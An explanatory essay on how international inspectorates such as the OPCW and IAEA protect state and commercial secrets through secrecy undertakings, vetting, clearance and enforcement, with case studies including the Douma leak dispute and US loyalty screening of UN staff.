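# Staffing rules for international inspectors who hold state and commercial secrets

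## What international inspectors learn and whom they serve

International inspectors are officials of treaty organisations who enter weapons plants, nuclear sites and private factories to check that governments are keeping their disarmament promises. They have to see things that the owners would rather keep secret, such as where an army stored its shells, how a company makes its product, and who buys it and in what quantity. The organisations therefore have rules on whom they can hire, what recruits must sign, which governments can object to an inspector and how long inspectors can stay in the job.

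Three such organisations have members across most of the world. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. It has 193 members, known as States Parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, a permanent staff in The Hague that does the daily work under a Director-General. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior has held that post since July 2026. The inspectors had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons by the end of August 2025, according to figures from UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. They also inspect the civilian chemical industry. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons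 watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported in November that a quarter of the OPCW's annual $91 million budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues, and that Dallafior would pause operational activities in December.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and also polices it. Its inspectors keep account of nuclear material so that a state cannot secretly divert fuel from a power programme to a bomb. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, compared this system with the chemical weapons treaty that diplomats were still negotiating. The IAEA accounts for three materials, plutonium, thorium and uranium, whose radioactivity makes them easier to find. A chemical inspectorate must deal with a very large number of substances and needs a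 wide range of equipment to detect them, so Greco expected its inspections to be more intrusive.

Unlike the other organizations, the preparatory commission of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, cannot carry out on-site inspections until its treaty takes effect. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The commission runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for nuclear explosions, and it trains people for future inspections.

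### Inside a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers ordinary industry because some chemicals used in weapons also go into legitimate products. It sorts the chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with a history as weapons and hardly any other use, Schedule 2 those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 those that industry uses in bulk. The UK government's guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) sets out what will happen to a British firm that makes more than ten tonnes a year of an ordinary Schedule 2 chemical.

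Each year the firm reports its activities to a government office, the UK National Authority, and the government declares them to the OPCW. The OPCW then uses an algorithm to select sites, based on each site's risk and the time since its last inspection. In British experience, a Schedule 2 site is inspected every three to four years. The firm gets at least 48 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. The British government has accepted each of them in advance. Three British escorts usually stay with them throughout: two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

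The inspectors arrive knowing little about the site because the declaration does not describe how the firm makes things, so the company has to tell them. It starts with a briefing of up to three hours on its history, the layout of the site, and where it makes the declared chemicals and in what amounts. The OPCW also recommends that the briefing cover the number of employees and the site's security features, such as fences, cameras and patrols, details that could help an intruder.

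The inspectors then tour the site. They can ask to see production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment works, and pilot plants, where a firm tests what it may sell next. In American plants, they may also follow the process lines and look over the outside of the reaction vessels, according to the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

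The paperwork probably gives away as much as the tour. For a Schedule 2 plant the inspectors draw up a material balance covering the three previous years and the current year to date. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* gives the sum for production:

opening inventory + amount produced = transfers + closing inventory

If a plant began the year with 5 tonnes, made 40 and ended with 8, it has to account for 37 tonnes. To check the figures, inspectors ask for selected batch records, and they can also look at sales invoices, delivery notes and import and export papers. Invoices normally name the customer and the price. The figures rarely match exactly, and the firm then has to explain the difference (waste, reblending, residue left in drums), which can mean explaining how well its process runs.

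American law calls most of this confidential business information. The definition in BIS's *Confidential Business Information* includes pricing, sales and research data, any chemical structure, and any plant design or operating method.

A firm does not have to show inspectors everything. Under what is called managed access, it can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection, log off computers, limit how many inspectors enter a room, or let them pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. But the British guide warns firms that routine concealment will arouse suspicion and bring more questions. If the inspectors cannot complete the balance, or cannot get into enough of the site, they record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other State Party that the country may be breaking the treaty. The firm itself can face prosecution. It must therefore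 let the inspectors see whatever bears on compliance, however valuable that is.

### From the firm to The Hague

A firm's secrets reach the secretariat by two routes, and its government is involved in both. In the first, the firm fills in its declaration, and the government adds a confidentiality marking and sends it to The Hague. The markings are "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected". The US government marks all the facility information in its declarations "protected". The secretariat can pass some of the declared information on to other States Parties, which must store it at the same level.

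The second path is the inspection. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes a draft report, which should contain only facts relevant to compliance. The company and the escorts read it, ask for changes where it is wrong or reveals too much, and agree on its classification. In Britain, the escorts then check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives and are taking nothing away without the firm's consent. American plants get back every record the team has read, unless they agree otherwise. The final report comes from The Hague about two weeks later.

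The legal basis for this is the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which forms part of the Convention. Under the Annex, information is confidential if the State Party it came from has designated it so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that State Party or the working of the Convention. Harm to a company is not in itself a ground. A firm therefore depends on its government to claim protection for it, and BIS tells American firms that it will not treat information as confidential business information unless they point it out. The arrangement also puts officials of the firm's own government in the same rooms as the inspectors, where they hear much of the same information.

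An escort can watch a laptop being wiped but cannot check what an inspector remembers. An experienced chemical engineer who has stood in front of a reactor and read three years of batch records goes home understanding something about that process. The annex forbids inspectors to record information they come across incidentally, and it limits circulation within the secretariat to officials who need the information for their task. Neither rule covers what an inspector has already understood, so the organisation has to rely on the inspector and needs rules about staff as well as documents.

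Governments have the same problem with military secrets, and there the stakes can be much higher. Syria is the largest current case. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that since March 2025 the secretariat had visited 20 locations there, interviewed experts from the old weapons programme and collected 19 samples. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages, which OPCW experts have scanned and are analysing. Some of what the staff learned was plainly dangerous. In August 2025 former weapons experts told them of 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, at a military base near Aleppo. The area was not safe enough for a visit until late January 2026. For some five months, then, officials of the secretariat knew where those cylinders were supposed to be, in a country where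 armed groups might well have wanted them. (When the team arrived the cylinders had gone. The Syrian authorities stated that they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, and opened an investigation.)

### Four dangers

An official who knows such things can do harm in four quite different ways.

An inspector might commit espionage by passing secrets to a government, usually his or her own, out of loyalty, for money or because of pressure on relatives at home. An inspector might also use secrets for private gain, by selling them or taking them to a new employer. This can happen without the theft of a document. For example, a former inspector who joins a chemical company and steers its engineers away from a method that failed at a rival's plant has passed on a trade secret. Inspectors can also reveal secrets through carelessness, by losing a bag or talking in a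 restaurant. Finally, a biased inspector might favour a state or a firm when choosing what to look at or what to write down.

Greco found two groups pressing for protection in 1991: the chemical industry, which worried about its commercial secrets, and governments, which worried about military ones. Some developing countries gave the risk to military secrets as a reason for resisting intrusive inspections. An inspector's bias hurts the other members of the treaty, who depend on the inspection report and may never discover that it is wrong.

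It is hard to establish how often any of this happens. Greco judged that the IAEA had managed confidentiality well, and that cases of alleged misconduct by its staff had been "few and not very significant". But he made that judgement 35 years ago and could count only the cases that somebody had noticed, which leaves out successful espionage. He was more concerned that the agency kept too much to itself, since a treaty's members also need enough openness to trust the findings. So there is some reason to think the dangers are manageable, but little evidence for ranking them by frequency.

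Deliberate leaks, carelessness and bias need to be considered separately, because a rule against one may do nothing about another. An inspector can keep a promise of secrecy and still leave an awkward fact out of a report. A background check may turn up debts or undisclosed ties to an intelligence service, but it is a poor predictor of who will leave a folder on a train. Restricting what each inspector sees means a lost folder reveals less, but it has no effect on whether the inspector is fair.

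### The international civil servant

The oldest answer to the question of loyalty is the legal idea of an official who works for an international organisation and, while doing so, for no government. The UN Charter of 1945 contains the standard version. Under Article 100, staff must not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and member states undertake to respect the staff's international character and not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the "paramount consideration" in hiring is securing the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, followed by "due regard" to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible.

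The Chemical Weapons Convention takes over most of this language. Paragraph 44 of Article VIII (reproduced on the legal site acts.co.za) repeats the ranking of competence above geography. It adds that only citizens of States Parties can serve as Director-General, inspectors or other professional and clerical staff, and that the organisation must keep its staff to the minimum it needs. Paragraph 46 bars staff from taking outside instructions, and paragraph 47 binds the states not to influence them. Whereas UN officials are responsible "only to the Organization", OPCW staff are responsible only to the Conference of the States Parties and the Executive Council, the two bodies in which the member governments sit. OPCW inspectors therefore answer to the member governments collectively but cannot take instructions from any one of them.

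Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter do not mention secrets. The IAEA's Statute pairs the two duties, forbidding staff to take outside instructions or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn on the job. In the chemical treaty, the duty of secrecy is in the confidentiality annex and covers disclosure to any state, including the official's own.

This is a lot to expect of people. The treaty tells an official to disregard her government, but it also requires her to be a citizen of a member state. She travels on a UN passport at work, but will probably go back to her own country to look for her next job. Her government may regard her post as part of its fair share. Paragraphs 46 and 47 place obligations on both officials and governments, but provide no way to check whether anyone is honouring them.

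Inspecting organisations use five kinds of staffing rule to fill that gap. Only clearance does much about carelessness, and no single kind of rule covers all four dangers.

| Rule | What it requires | Danger it chiefly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy undertaking | Each official signs a promise not to disclose, which at the OPCW runs for five years after the job ends | Private gain, and passing secrets to a government |
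| Vetting and clearance | The organisation checks a person's background and decides which confidential information he or she can see | Espionage and private gain through the check; carelessness through the limit on access |
| Nationality rules | The organisation spreads posts across its membership, and a state can refuse a particular inspector | Bias, and espionage by nationals of a rival |
| Limits on staff lent by governments | The organisation restricts or refuses officials who expect to return to the government that sent them | Espionage for the lending government, and bias towards it |
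| Limited tenure | Staff leave after a fixed period, seven years for most OPCW professionals | Bias that grows with long attachment, and the build-up of secrets in one person |

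## Secrecy undertakings and what enforces them

The secrecy undertaking is the easiest of the five rules to apply, because each recruit only has to sign a document. How much it protects anyone depends on what happens to a person who breaks it, and international organisations have trouble enforcing it. They have no police or criminal courts, and their officials have immunity from the courts of the member states.

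### What an inspector promises

Part B of the Confidentiality Annex contains the chemical treaty's rules for its own staff, and paragraph 7 is the central one. It forbids inspectors and other officials to disclose confidential information to unauthorised persons "even after termination of their functions". It also forbids them to pass any information they have through their work on a State Party, confidential or not, to any state, organisation or person outside the secretariat. An inspector who tells a friend in her own foreign ministry which plant she visited last week has broken this second ban, even if nobody ever marked the fact secret.

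The rest of part B mostly covers everyday handling of confidential information. Every post has a written description that specifies how much confidential information its holder needs. Inspectors can request only what their mandate requires and must not record incidental information. The secretariat has to remind staff of the penalties for improper disclosure. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2018), which fills in the details of the Annex, adds that staff should receive new training, preferably within three months, when a reorganisation changes who handles secret material. Managers who appraise an official must look specifically at his or her record of protecting confidential information, so an inspector who leaves files on her desk can in principle receive a worse appraisal without having leaked anything. These are sensible measures against carelessness, but appraisals do not constrain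 former staff.

The Annex forbids disclosure, but a person can exploit a secret without disclosing it, for instance by buying shares. Regulation 1.6 of the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, which set the secretariat's terms of employment, addresses this. Officials must not "at any time" use non-public information they know through their job to private advantage, and must not publish anything based on it without the Director-General's written approval.

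### The five-year agreement

These duties have no end date, but the secrecy agreement that each official signs expires five years after the official leaves. Paragraph 9 of the OPCW Annex sets this limit, and the secretariat uses one standard text for all staff, according to the OPCW's *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), a chapter of its collected legal texts. The agreement of an inspector who left in June 2021 therefore expired in June 2026, but her duty under paragraph 7 lasts for life.

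How much the agreement's five-year limit matters depends on what a signature adds to a duty that exists anyway. The treaty binds states, and a national judge may be unsure what weight to give an international body's internal staff rules. A signed promise from a named person is easier to enforce. The Policy on Confidentiality requires the Director-General to review the agreement for "its possible use in legal action" when a serious case might go to court. That option ends after five years. The agreement may then even help the defence, since a lawyer can argue that the OPCW chose five years as long enough.

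A fixed term suits some secrets but not others. The prices in a 2020 sales ledger are worth little by 2026, but a reaction route that gives a firm a competitive advantage can stay valuable for decades, and a method of making nerve agent is never safe to share. Negotiators of an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention proposed a better rule. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft as it stood in February 2000. Much of it follows the chemical annex closely, but staff would have promised silence "for an unlimited period" after leaving, except about information that the organisation had declassified or officially released. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, so no inspector ever signed this undertaking.

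The treaties behind the nuclear inspectorates set no time limit on the duty of secrecy. The IAEA's Statute does not mention people who have left, however. The rule is firmer at Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors check nuclear material in the European Union. Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty obliges officials to keep classified information secret after their duties end.

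### From a suspicion to a courtroom

At the OPCW, the Director-General must investigate if a State Party alleges a breach of confidentiality, or if concrete facts make it reasonable to believe one has occurred. A firm can also report a suspected breach, but its allegation alone does not oblige the Director-General to act. Under OPCW policy, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, regardless of intent or consequences. An official also commits a violation by ignoring the handling rules so badly that a leak becomes a clear risk, even if no information gets out.

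The Director-General directs the inquiry personally, though a senior official can carry out the work. If a preliminary review finds a case to answer and a State Party's interests are at stake, the Executive Council is told that an investigation is under way. Investigators can collect documents, interview staff in confidence, and consult the governments and firms concerned, but they cannot use coercion. During the investigation, the Director-General can cut off suspects' access to information or suspend them, normally with pay and for no more than three months. The final report grades the breach by whether it was deliberate, what damage it did and what the person gained from it. Those directly involved get the full report, and other States Parties can ask for an edited version.

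Penalties for serving staff range from written censure to dismissal, and include loss of salary steps, suspension without pay and demotion. A Joint Disciplinary Committee of three people, one of whom the staff elect, normally advises before a penalty is imposed. But a serious breach of the confidentiality policy counts as serious misconduct, for which the Director-General can dismiss an official at once. The official can then ask the committee to review the decision, appeal to an internal Appeals Council, and finally go to an administrative tribunal.

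Former staff face much lighter penalties than serving staff. The Director-General can censure them in writing, bar them from working at the OPCW again, and take away financial or other entitlements, such as those in the Provident Fund, the organisation's savings scheme for staff. The Director-General does not need advice from the Joint Disciplinary Committee to do this, so former staff also have fewer safeguards. The financial penalty may become less effective, because the current staff rules provide for membership of the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund and mention the Provident Fund only among the transitional measures. The UN fund is a separate body, so the Director-General probably cannot take away a pension there as easily.

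An inspector who breaches a secrecy undertaking can face a waiver of immunity as well as discipline. International officials have immunity so that a government cannot prosecute an inspector for an unwelcome finding, but it belongs to the organisation rather than the individual, and the Director-General can lift it. The policy allows a waiver only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established who was responsible, and somebody has suffered damage as a result. An inspector caught handing over a file before the buyer can use it might therefore escape a waiver. The official can also appeal against a waiver.

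Even when an inspector no longer has immunity, some country still has to prosecute. If a Brazilian inspector living in The Hague sells a German plant's process data to a company in Singapore, four countries have a connection to the act. Those that can try it have concurrent jurisdiction if there is more than one. Two or three may want the case, but it is also possible that none has a law that fits, because official-secrets laws usually protect a country's own secrets and trade-secrets laws vary widely.

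The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) did not resolve the problem of concurrent jurisdiction. The group, chaired by Antony Taubman of Australia, was also tasked with considering the use of national law against people or companies that breach confidentiality, and compensation for losses. It had little time, and nobody had made a new proposal on either of these topics. It added a general passage on jurisdiction to the draft policy and recommended that governments and the secretariat keep studying the practical question, including concurrent jurisdiction. The report also noted "the importance of credible and reliable sanctions" after a serious breach.

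The general passage puts only a weak duty on states to take legal action. Legal proceedings "should" follow a waiver if the Director-General or an affected State Party asks for them, and each state decides case by case whether its own law applies. The policy as revised in 2017 obliges states to take appropriate legal action only "to the extent possible". It would be hard to accuse a government of breaking the treaty if it reviewed a case and took no action.

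The Euratom Treaty goes further in Article 194, which requires each member state to treat a breach of the secrecy duty as an offence against its own security, and to prosecute an offender within its jurisdiction if the European Commission or another member state concerned requests it. This settles in advance which law applies and who can demand a trial. The OPCW would find the rule difficult to copy, because governments would have to trust one another's courts with their secrets, and some of its members are enemies.

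### Who bears the loss

A firm whose process has leaked will probably care more about compensation than about a conviction, but the OPCW will not compensate it. Paragraph 22 of the OPCW Annex provides that the organisation "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by members of the secretariat. *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff*, an article on international liability, describes the OPCW's regime as different from that of other international organisations, despite its staff's wide access to members' chemical activities.

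The rule that the OPCW does not pay damages for inspectors' leaks was probably adopted for financial reasons. Governments fund the OPCW, so if it paid damages they would all be paying for one inspector's crime, and a single claim from a large chemical company could exceed the whole annual budget. The rule also gives the OPCW less reason to spend money on preventing leaks, although it would still suffer if governments stopped trusting it with information.

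The firm could sue the inspector, but the immunity may block the suit, and few inspectors could cover an industrial loss. It could sue the buyer of the secret, if it can identify them. It could also seek compensation from its own government, which let the inspectors in. But the Annex does not oblige governments to compensate their firms, and the 1995 group agreed only that the subject needed further study. The group's draft left compensation to each state, or to separate arrangements between a state and the OPCW.

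Disputes can go to the Confidentiality Commission, which the Annex created for breaches involving both a State Party and the organisation. It still meets every year, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement at the Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* dates from October 2025. Under the rules that the 1995 group drafted, the Commission has 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regions, who serve in a personal capacity and take no direction from the secretariat. A government that is unhappy with the Director-General's report on a breach can ask for the Commission to meet.

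The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only when the dispute is between two States Parties and both have agreed to accept one. Firms cannot bring cases. The draft biological protocol would have helped them a little by letting a state start a dispute because its companies "have suffered from damage" through a breach, but the government would still have decided whether to bring the claim. In most cases, the firm whose secret leaked would bear the loss.

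### An inspector who joins a competitor in year six

Suppose a chemical engineer leaves the OPCW in 2020 and in 2026 takes a senior job at a company whose main rival she inspected in 2018. The Annex contains no cooling-off period, so she is free to accept. She brings no documents, but in her first month she advises her colleagues to drop a catalyst that she saw fail at the rival's plant, which saves them a year of work.

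She has broken Regulation 1.6, which bans private use at any time, and probably paragraph 7 as well. Her secrecy agreement ended in 2025. Nothing will happen to her unless the rival finds out, which is unlikely because a competitor that avoids a mistake leaves very little trace.

If a former inspector takes a job in industry and a rival company suspects her of disclosing its secrets, the company has to persuade its government to complain to the OPCW in The Hague. The Director-General must then investigate. Serving staff must supply the facts they know, but there is no obvious way to make a former inspector talk. If the finding goes against her, she may receive a letter of censure, lose any chance of returning to the OPCW, and forfeit any entitlements she still has there. These penalties do little to deter someone with a well-paid industrial job.

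Immunity would probably not protect the former inspector, because former officials keep it only for what they did during their service, and she gave the advice six years later. The rival's best hope is therefore an ordinary trade-secrets suit in a national court against her and her new employer. The rival would have to prove where the advice came from, perhaps using OPCW records that the organisation has no duty to hand over. Her lawyers would cite the expired secrecy agreement in her defence.

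If she had given the same advice in year three, the agreement would still have been in force, and the rival would have had one more argument in court but just as much trouble detecting the leak. A lifelong agreement would therefore be a small, inexpensive improvement. A temporary bar on certain jobs would do more, because it is much easier to check where a former inspector works than what she says in a meeting.

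### The Douma inspectors

The OPCW has had one very public test of its power over former staff. In April 2018 an attack killed around 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW sent a Fact-Finding Mission, whose final report in March 2019 found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine had been used. Western governments blamed the Syrian government. Syria and Russia rejected the report and said the attack was staged.

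Then internal papers leaked. One was an assessment that questioned the findings. Another was an email that WikiLeaks published, in which a team member accused the OPCW of altering the investigators' original findings to make the evidence look more conclusive. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, opened an investigation in May 2019 and announced the results on 6 February 2020. According to a news report from that day in the CIMPLE archive, he said that two former officials, whom he called Inspectors A and B, "are not whistleblowers" but people "who could not accept that their views are not backed by evidence".

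The OPCW accused Inspector A of misleading university professors into thinking they were helping with an official engineering study of the chlorine cylinders. It found that he had travelled abroad twice to meet them and had given them a USB stick containing "highly protected" information, its highest classification. He then used their work in his own assessment, a version of which appeared on the website of a group that disputes Western accounts of the war. Inspector B had helped draft an interim report and left the OPCW in August 2018. According to the OPCW, he kept seeking access to the investigation and influence over it, although the team did most of its work after he left. Both men refused to cooperate with the inquiry.

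One of the two former employees, Brendan Whelan, took the matter to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal in Geneva, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. Whelan (2026) reported in May in The Grayzone, a website that has supported his case, that the tribunal had ordered the OPCW to reverse its decision to sanction him and to pay damages. He called this a defeat for an employer that had shunned him for challenging its conclusions, but conceded it was not "an absolute win". Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), which is hostile to Whelan, confirms that the tribunal ordered the OPCW to compensate him. It describes the claim that the attack was staged as contrary to abundant evidence, and his supporters as defenders of the fallen Assad government who had seized on the ruling.

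An employment tribunal judges how an employer treated a member of staff. It can set aside a sanction because the person did nothing wrong, because the procedure was unfair, or because the penalty had no proper basis in the rules. An order reversing a sanction therefore does not establish what happened in Douma or permit other inspectors to publish.

The leaks came in 2019, well within five years of Inspector B's departure, when the rules on former staff should have been at their strongest. Al-Bab reports that the OPCW censured Whelan and the other former employee in 2020. Censure was the only visible penalty after a long investigation into a leak that embarrassed the organisation worldwide, and the tribunal removed Whelan's six years later. This precedent would do little to deter an official who planned to sell a secret.

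The dispute also exposed a conflict between secrecy and dissent. The OPCW has a serious case for strict secrecy, because governments hand over sensitive material on the understanding that no individual inspector will decide to release it. An inspector who saw only part of an investigation may also be honestly wrong about the whole. If sincere disagreement excused a leak, almost any leaker could claim it. Under the policy, intention is therefore not part of the definition of a breach and matters only in judging how serious the breach was.

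An inspector may be right to believe that her superiors have altered a finding for political reasons, but paragraph 7 still forbids her to tell any state, including the governments on the Executive Council, to which the secretariat answers. The Annex gives her no outside channel. If she goes public, the Director-General directs the investigation of her, even if he has already defended the disputed report, as he had in 2020. A tribunal can correct the result, but in Whelan's case that took six years.

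A better arrangement would let an inspector take such a concern to someone with the necessary clearance who does not work for the Director-General. That person would hear the complaint, and the secret would stay among people entitled to know it. The Confidentiality Commission already has members who are independent of the secretariat and must protect what they learn, but at present only governments and the organisation itself can bring disputes to it.

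## Vetting and clearance

A secrecy undertaking can be enforced only after someone has disclosed a secret, and the Douma case suggests that it has little force even then. Inspecting organisations therefore also try to keep secrets from people who might misuse them, by choosing staff carefully and limiting what each person sees. The terms for these two measures are used inconsistently, and "has clearance" can mean any of four things when said of an inspector.

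Before the OPCW hires, say, a Polish chemist who used to work in an army laboratory, it may run a recruitment check to find out whether she holds the degree she claims and whether she has a criminal record. Poland may already have given her a national security clearance, which is a government's decision that she can handle its own secrets, usually made after a search of police and intelligence files. That clearance has no force at the OPCW. To see the OPCW's confidential information, she needs the organisation's own permission, which its rules also call clearance and which depends on the post she fills. Even with that permission, she may open only the files she needs for her work. If her clearance covers the most sensitive category but she is spending the week on an inspection in Brazil, she may not open a file on a Canadian plant.

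The recruitment check and the national clearance are judgements about a person. OPCW clearance and the need-to-know requirement restrict access, however trustworthy the person is. The OPCW's confidentiality rules cover access in detail but contain very little on judging people.

### Access that goes with the post

The Annex requires a written description of every post, which sets the scope of access before anyone applies for the job. According to the OPCW's vacancy notice *Head Confidentiality and Information Security*, the Head's office keeps a Statement of Access to Confidential Information for every staff member, setting out what that person's post requires them to know. The office works with human resources when people join or move, and it has a say in who can enter the secure rooms and use the secure computer network. An inspector who transfers to a training job should therefore lose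 access to inspection files, even if her conduct has been good.

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality also separates how sensitive information is from who should receive it. Sensitivity determines the marking. Information is "protected" if a leak may cause substantial damage to a state, a firm or the treaty, and "highly protected" if a leak may cause serious damage. Process flow diagrams, site plans and lists of customers with the quantities each buys would normally get the higher marking. Who receives the information depends on its subject and the task in hand, so an official with clearance for highly protected material cannot read everything at that level.

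Two storage rules reduce the damage that even a well-cleared official could do. As far as effective verification allows, the secretariat must store information in a form that does not identify the plant it came from. Plans or photographs that inspectors need only on site can stay there under lock and key, so staff in The Hague do not hold copies they could leak.

Paragraph 11 of the OPCW Annex requires the secretariat to notify a State Party at least 30 days before clearing an employee for confidential information about activities on that state's territory. If an analyst in The Hague is due to take over the files on German industry on 1 March 2027, the secretariat must notify Germany by 30 January. It does not have to give separate notice for inspectors, because it has already sent the state their names for designation, and the state can refuse them at that point.

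The paragraph does not give Germany the same right over the analyst. German officials could use the 30 days to search their own files for the name and object in private. A Director-General would probably listen to a serious objection, but the text does not oblige her to. This seems the wrong way round, because an inspector sees one site for a few days, while an analyst at headquarters might read declarations from every plant in the country for years. The negotiators may have thought more carefully about who would enter the country than about who would read its files.

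The notice period is still a kind of vetting, and a rather sensible one, because the government whose secrets are at risk does the checking and has every reason to be thorough. The drawback is that Germany, for example, probably has nothing on file about a chemist from Kenya or Peru.

### What the organisations check before hiring

Neither the OPCW Annex nor the Policy's list of the secretariat's confidentiality duties includes a background check. The OPCW's advertisement *Inspector (P-3)*, which closed in February 2026, does not mention a criminal record check, a security clearance or an interview about finances and foreign contacts. It requires a relevant degree and at least five years' experience, or more experience for people with lesser qualifications. It also describes a three-phase physical test of whether candidates can work in heat inside a sealed suit, and commits them to the secretariat's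 confidentiality manual.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires "integrity" of staff and leaves the Director-General to assess it. The IAEA's Statute and the test-ban treaty also require integrity without prescribing a way to check for it. Checks may still take place, since employers often take up references without advertising the fact, and one vacancy notice is weak evidence of hiring practice. New inspectors also serve six months on probation, which gives their managers some chance to notice a problem. But a company knows only that its own government has accepted the inspectors, and it cannot tell from these documents whether anyone has checked their backgrounds.

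### The argument for national vetting

An obvious remedy is for an inspectorate to hire only people whom their own governments have cleared. The argument for this rule requires three assumptions to be true: governments hold the records that a proper check needs, a clearance based on those records predicts who will be loyal, and loyalty to the state is the loyalty that the organisation wants, or close enough to it.

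National governments can generally check records that an international inspectorate cannot. An office in The Hague, for example, cannot look up a conviction in Lagos or an intelligence report in Paris, but the Nigerian and French governments can. Some states keep poor records, though, and the records on an engineer who has worked in four countries are spread across all four.

A worse problem is that the state holding an official's records may be the state he would spy for. A government that wants an agent in the secretariat will certify that his record is clean, and no other member can inspect the file. National vetting is therefore weakest against the kind of spying that the other members have most reason to fear. It might still catch someone who works for another country's intelligence service or sells secrets for money.

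For 33 years the United States screened its own citizens for jobs in international organisations, which is a good historical test of the other two premises.

### Loyalty checks on Americans at the UN

In the early 1950s congressional investigators accused the UN of harbouring American communists, and Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, dismissed staff who refused to answer the investigators' questions. A commission of jurists advised him not to employ any American he had reasonable grounds to believe was engaged, or likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. It also advised that the US government should give him the information he needed to decide. President Truman set up a procedure for this by executive order on 9 January 1953. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) contains the order as later presidents amended it.

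The UN sent the State Department the name of each American it employed or wanted to employ. Officials searched the files of the FBI, the civil service, military intelligence and any other agency that seemed relevant. If they found anything "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full field investigation, and a loyalty board offered the person a hearing. The board decided whether, in its opinion, there was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government, and the Secretary of State passed that opinion to the Secretary-General. By arrangement, the same procedure covered Americans in other bodies, including UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency.

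The opinion was formally only advice, and the order's preamble acknowledges that choosing staff was the Secretary-General's business, but in practice the opinion was hard to ignore. The case of Peter Duberg, recounted in the International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956), shows why.

Duberg had worked for UNESCO since 1949 on a fixed-term contract that was due to end in December 1954. In February 1953 the US representative sent him a questionnaire under the new order, and a year later the loyalty board sent him another. He answered neither. In June 1954 the board invited him to appear before it at the US embassy in Paris. He refused and told UNESCO's Director-General that he did so for reasons of conscience. The Director-General had just announced that he would offer another year to all professional staff with expiring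 contracts whose services were needed and who met the standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. He did not offer Duberg the extra year, writing that he could not accept Duberg's conduct as consistent with the integrity the job required.

Duberg lost his post because he refused to submit to the examination, although no one had found him disloyal or disputed that he was good at his work.

A majority of UNESCO's appeals board recommended that the Director-General reverse the decision, but he declined. Duberg then went to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled on Whelan's case some seventy years later. It found for him in April 1955, and for three colleagues in much the same position. The tribunal held that the head of an international organisation could not take part in carrying out one member government's policy. UNESCO's executive board challenged the judgments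 at the International Court of Justice, which upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in October 1956, so the judgments stood. The UN's own tribunal had already ruled for several of the staff whom Lie dismissed, and in 1954 the Court had advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay their compensation.

These rulings protected existing staff who could rely on a contract and staff rules. They did little for applicants, who had no terms of appointment to enforce, and the screening continued for another thirty years.

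### The American courts end the programme

In 1970 David Ozonoff, a doctor who specialised in international health, applied to the World Health Organization (WHO) for a six-month appointment to write a monograph. The FBI carried out a full background investigation, the State Department made inquiries abroad, and after several months the government concluded that it had no reasonable doubt of his loyalty. He wrote the monograph, and WHO officials told him they would like to have him back. American officials told him he would need a new clearance, and he sued.

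In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, ruled in Ozonoff's favour. The order listed "advocacy of revolution" and advocacy of sedition among the things the board could consider. The judges found this so broad that a person who wanted an international job would sensibly keep quiet about politics altogether, which is what the constitutional protection of free speech exists to prevent. They also found that the government had not identified any harm that might come from letting people like Ozonoff work for the WHO without such an inquiry. The ruling covered only WHO applicants and left open whether a president could issue such an order at all.

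William Hinton's case ended the programme. Hinton was an agriculturalist who had written several books on China. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hired him in 1980 as a consultant on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia, and the US government cleared him each year from 1980 to 1982. In 1983 it did not, and the FAO told him that it could not complete his appointment without clearance. He returned to the grassland as an employee of the Chinese government. If the check was meant to protect the United States from Americans with divided loyalties, it served that purpose poorly in his case.

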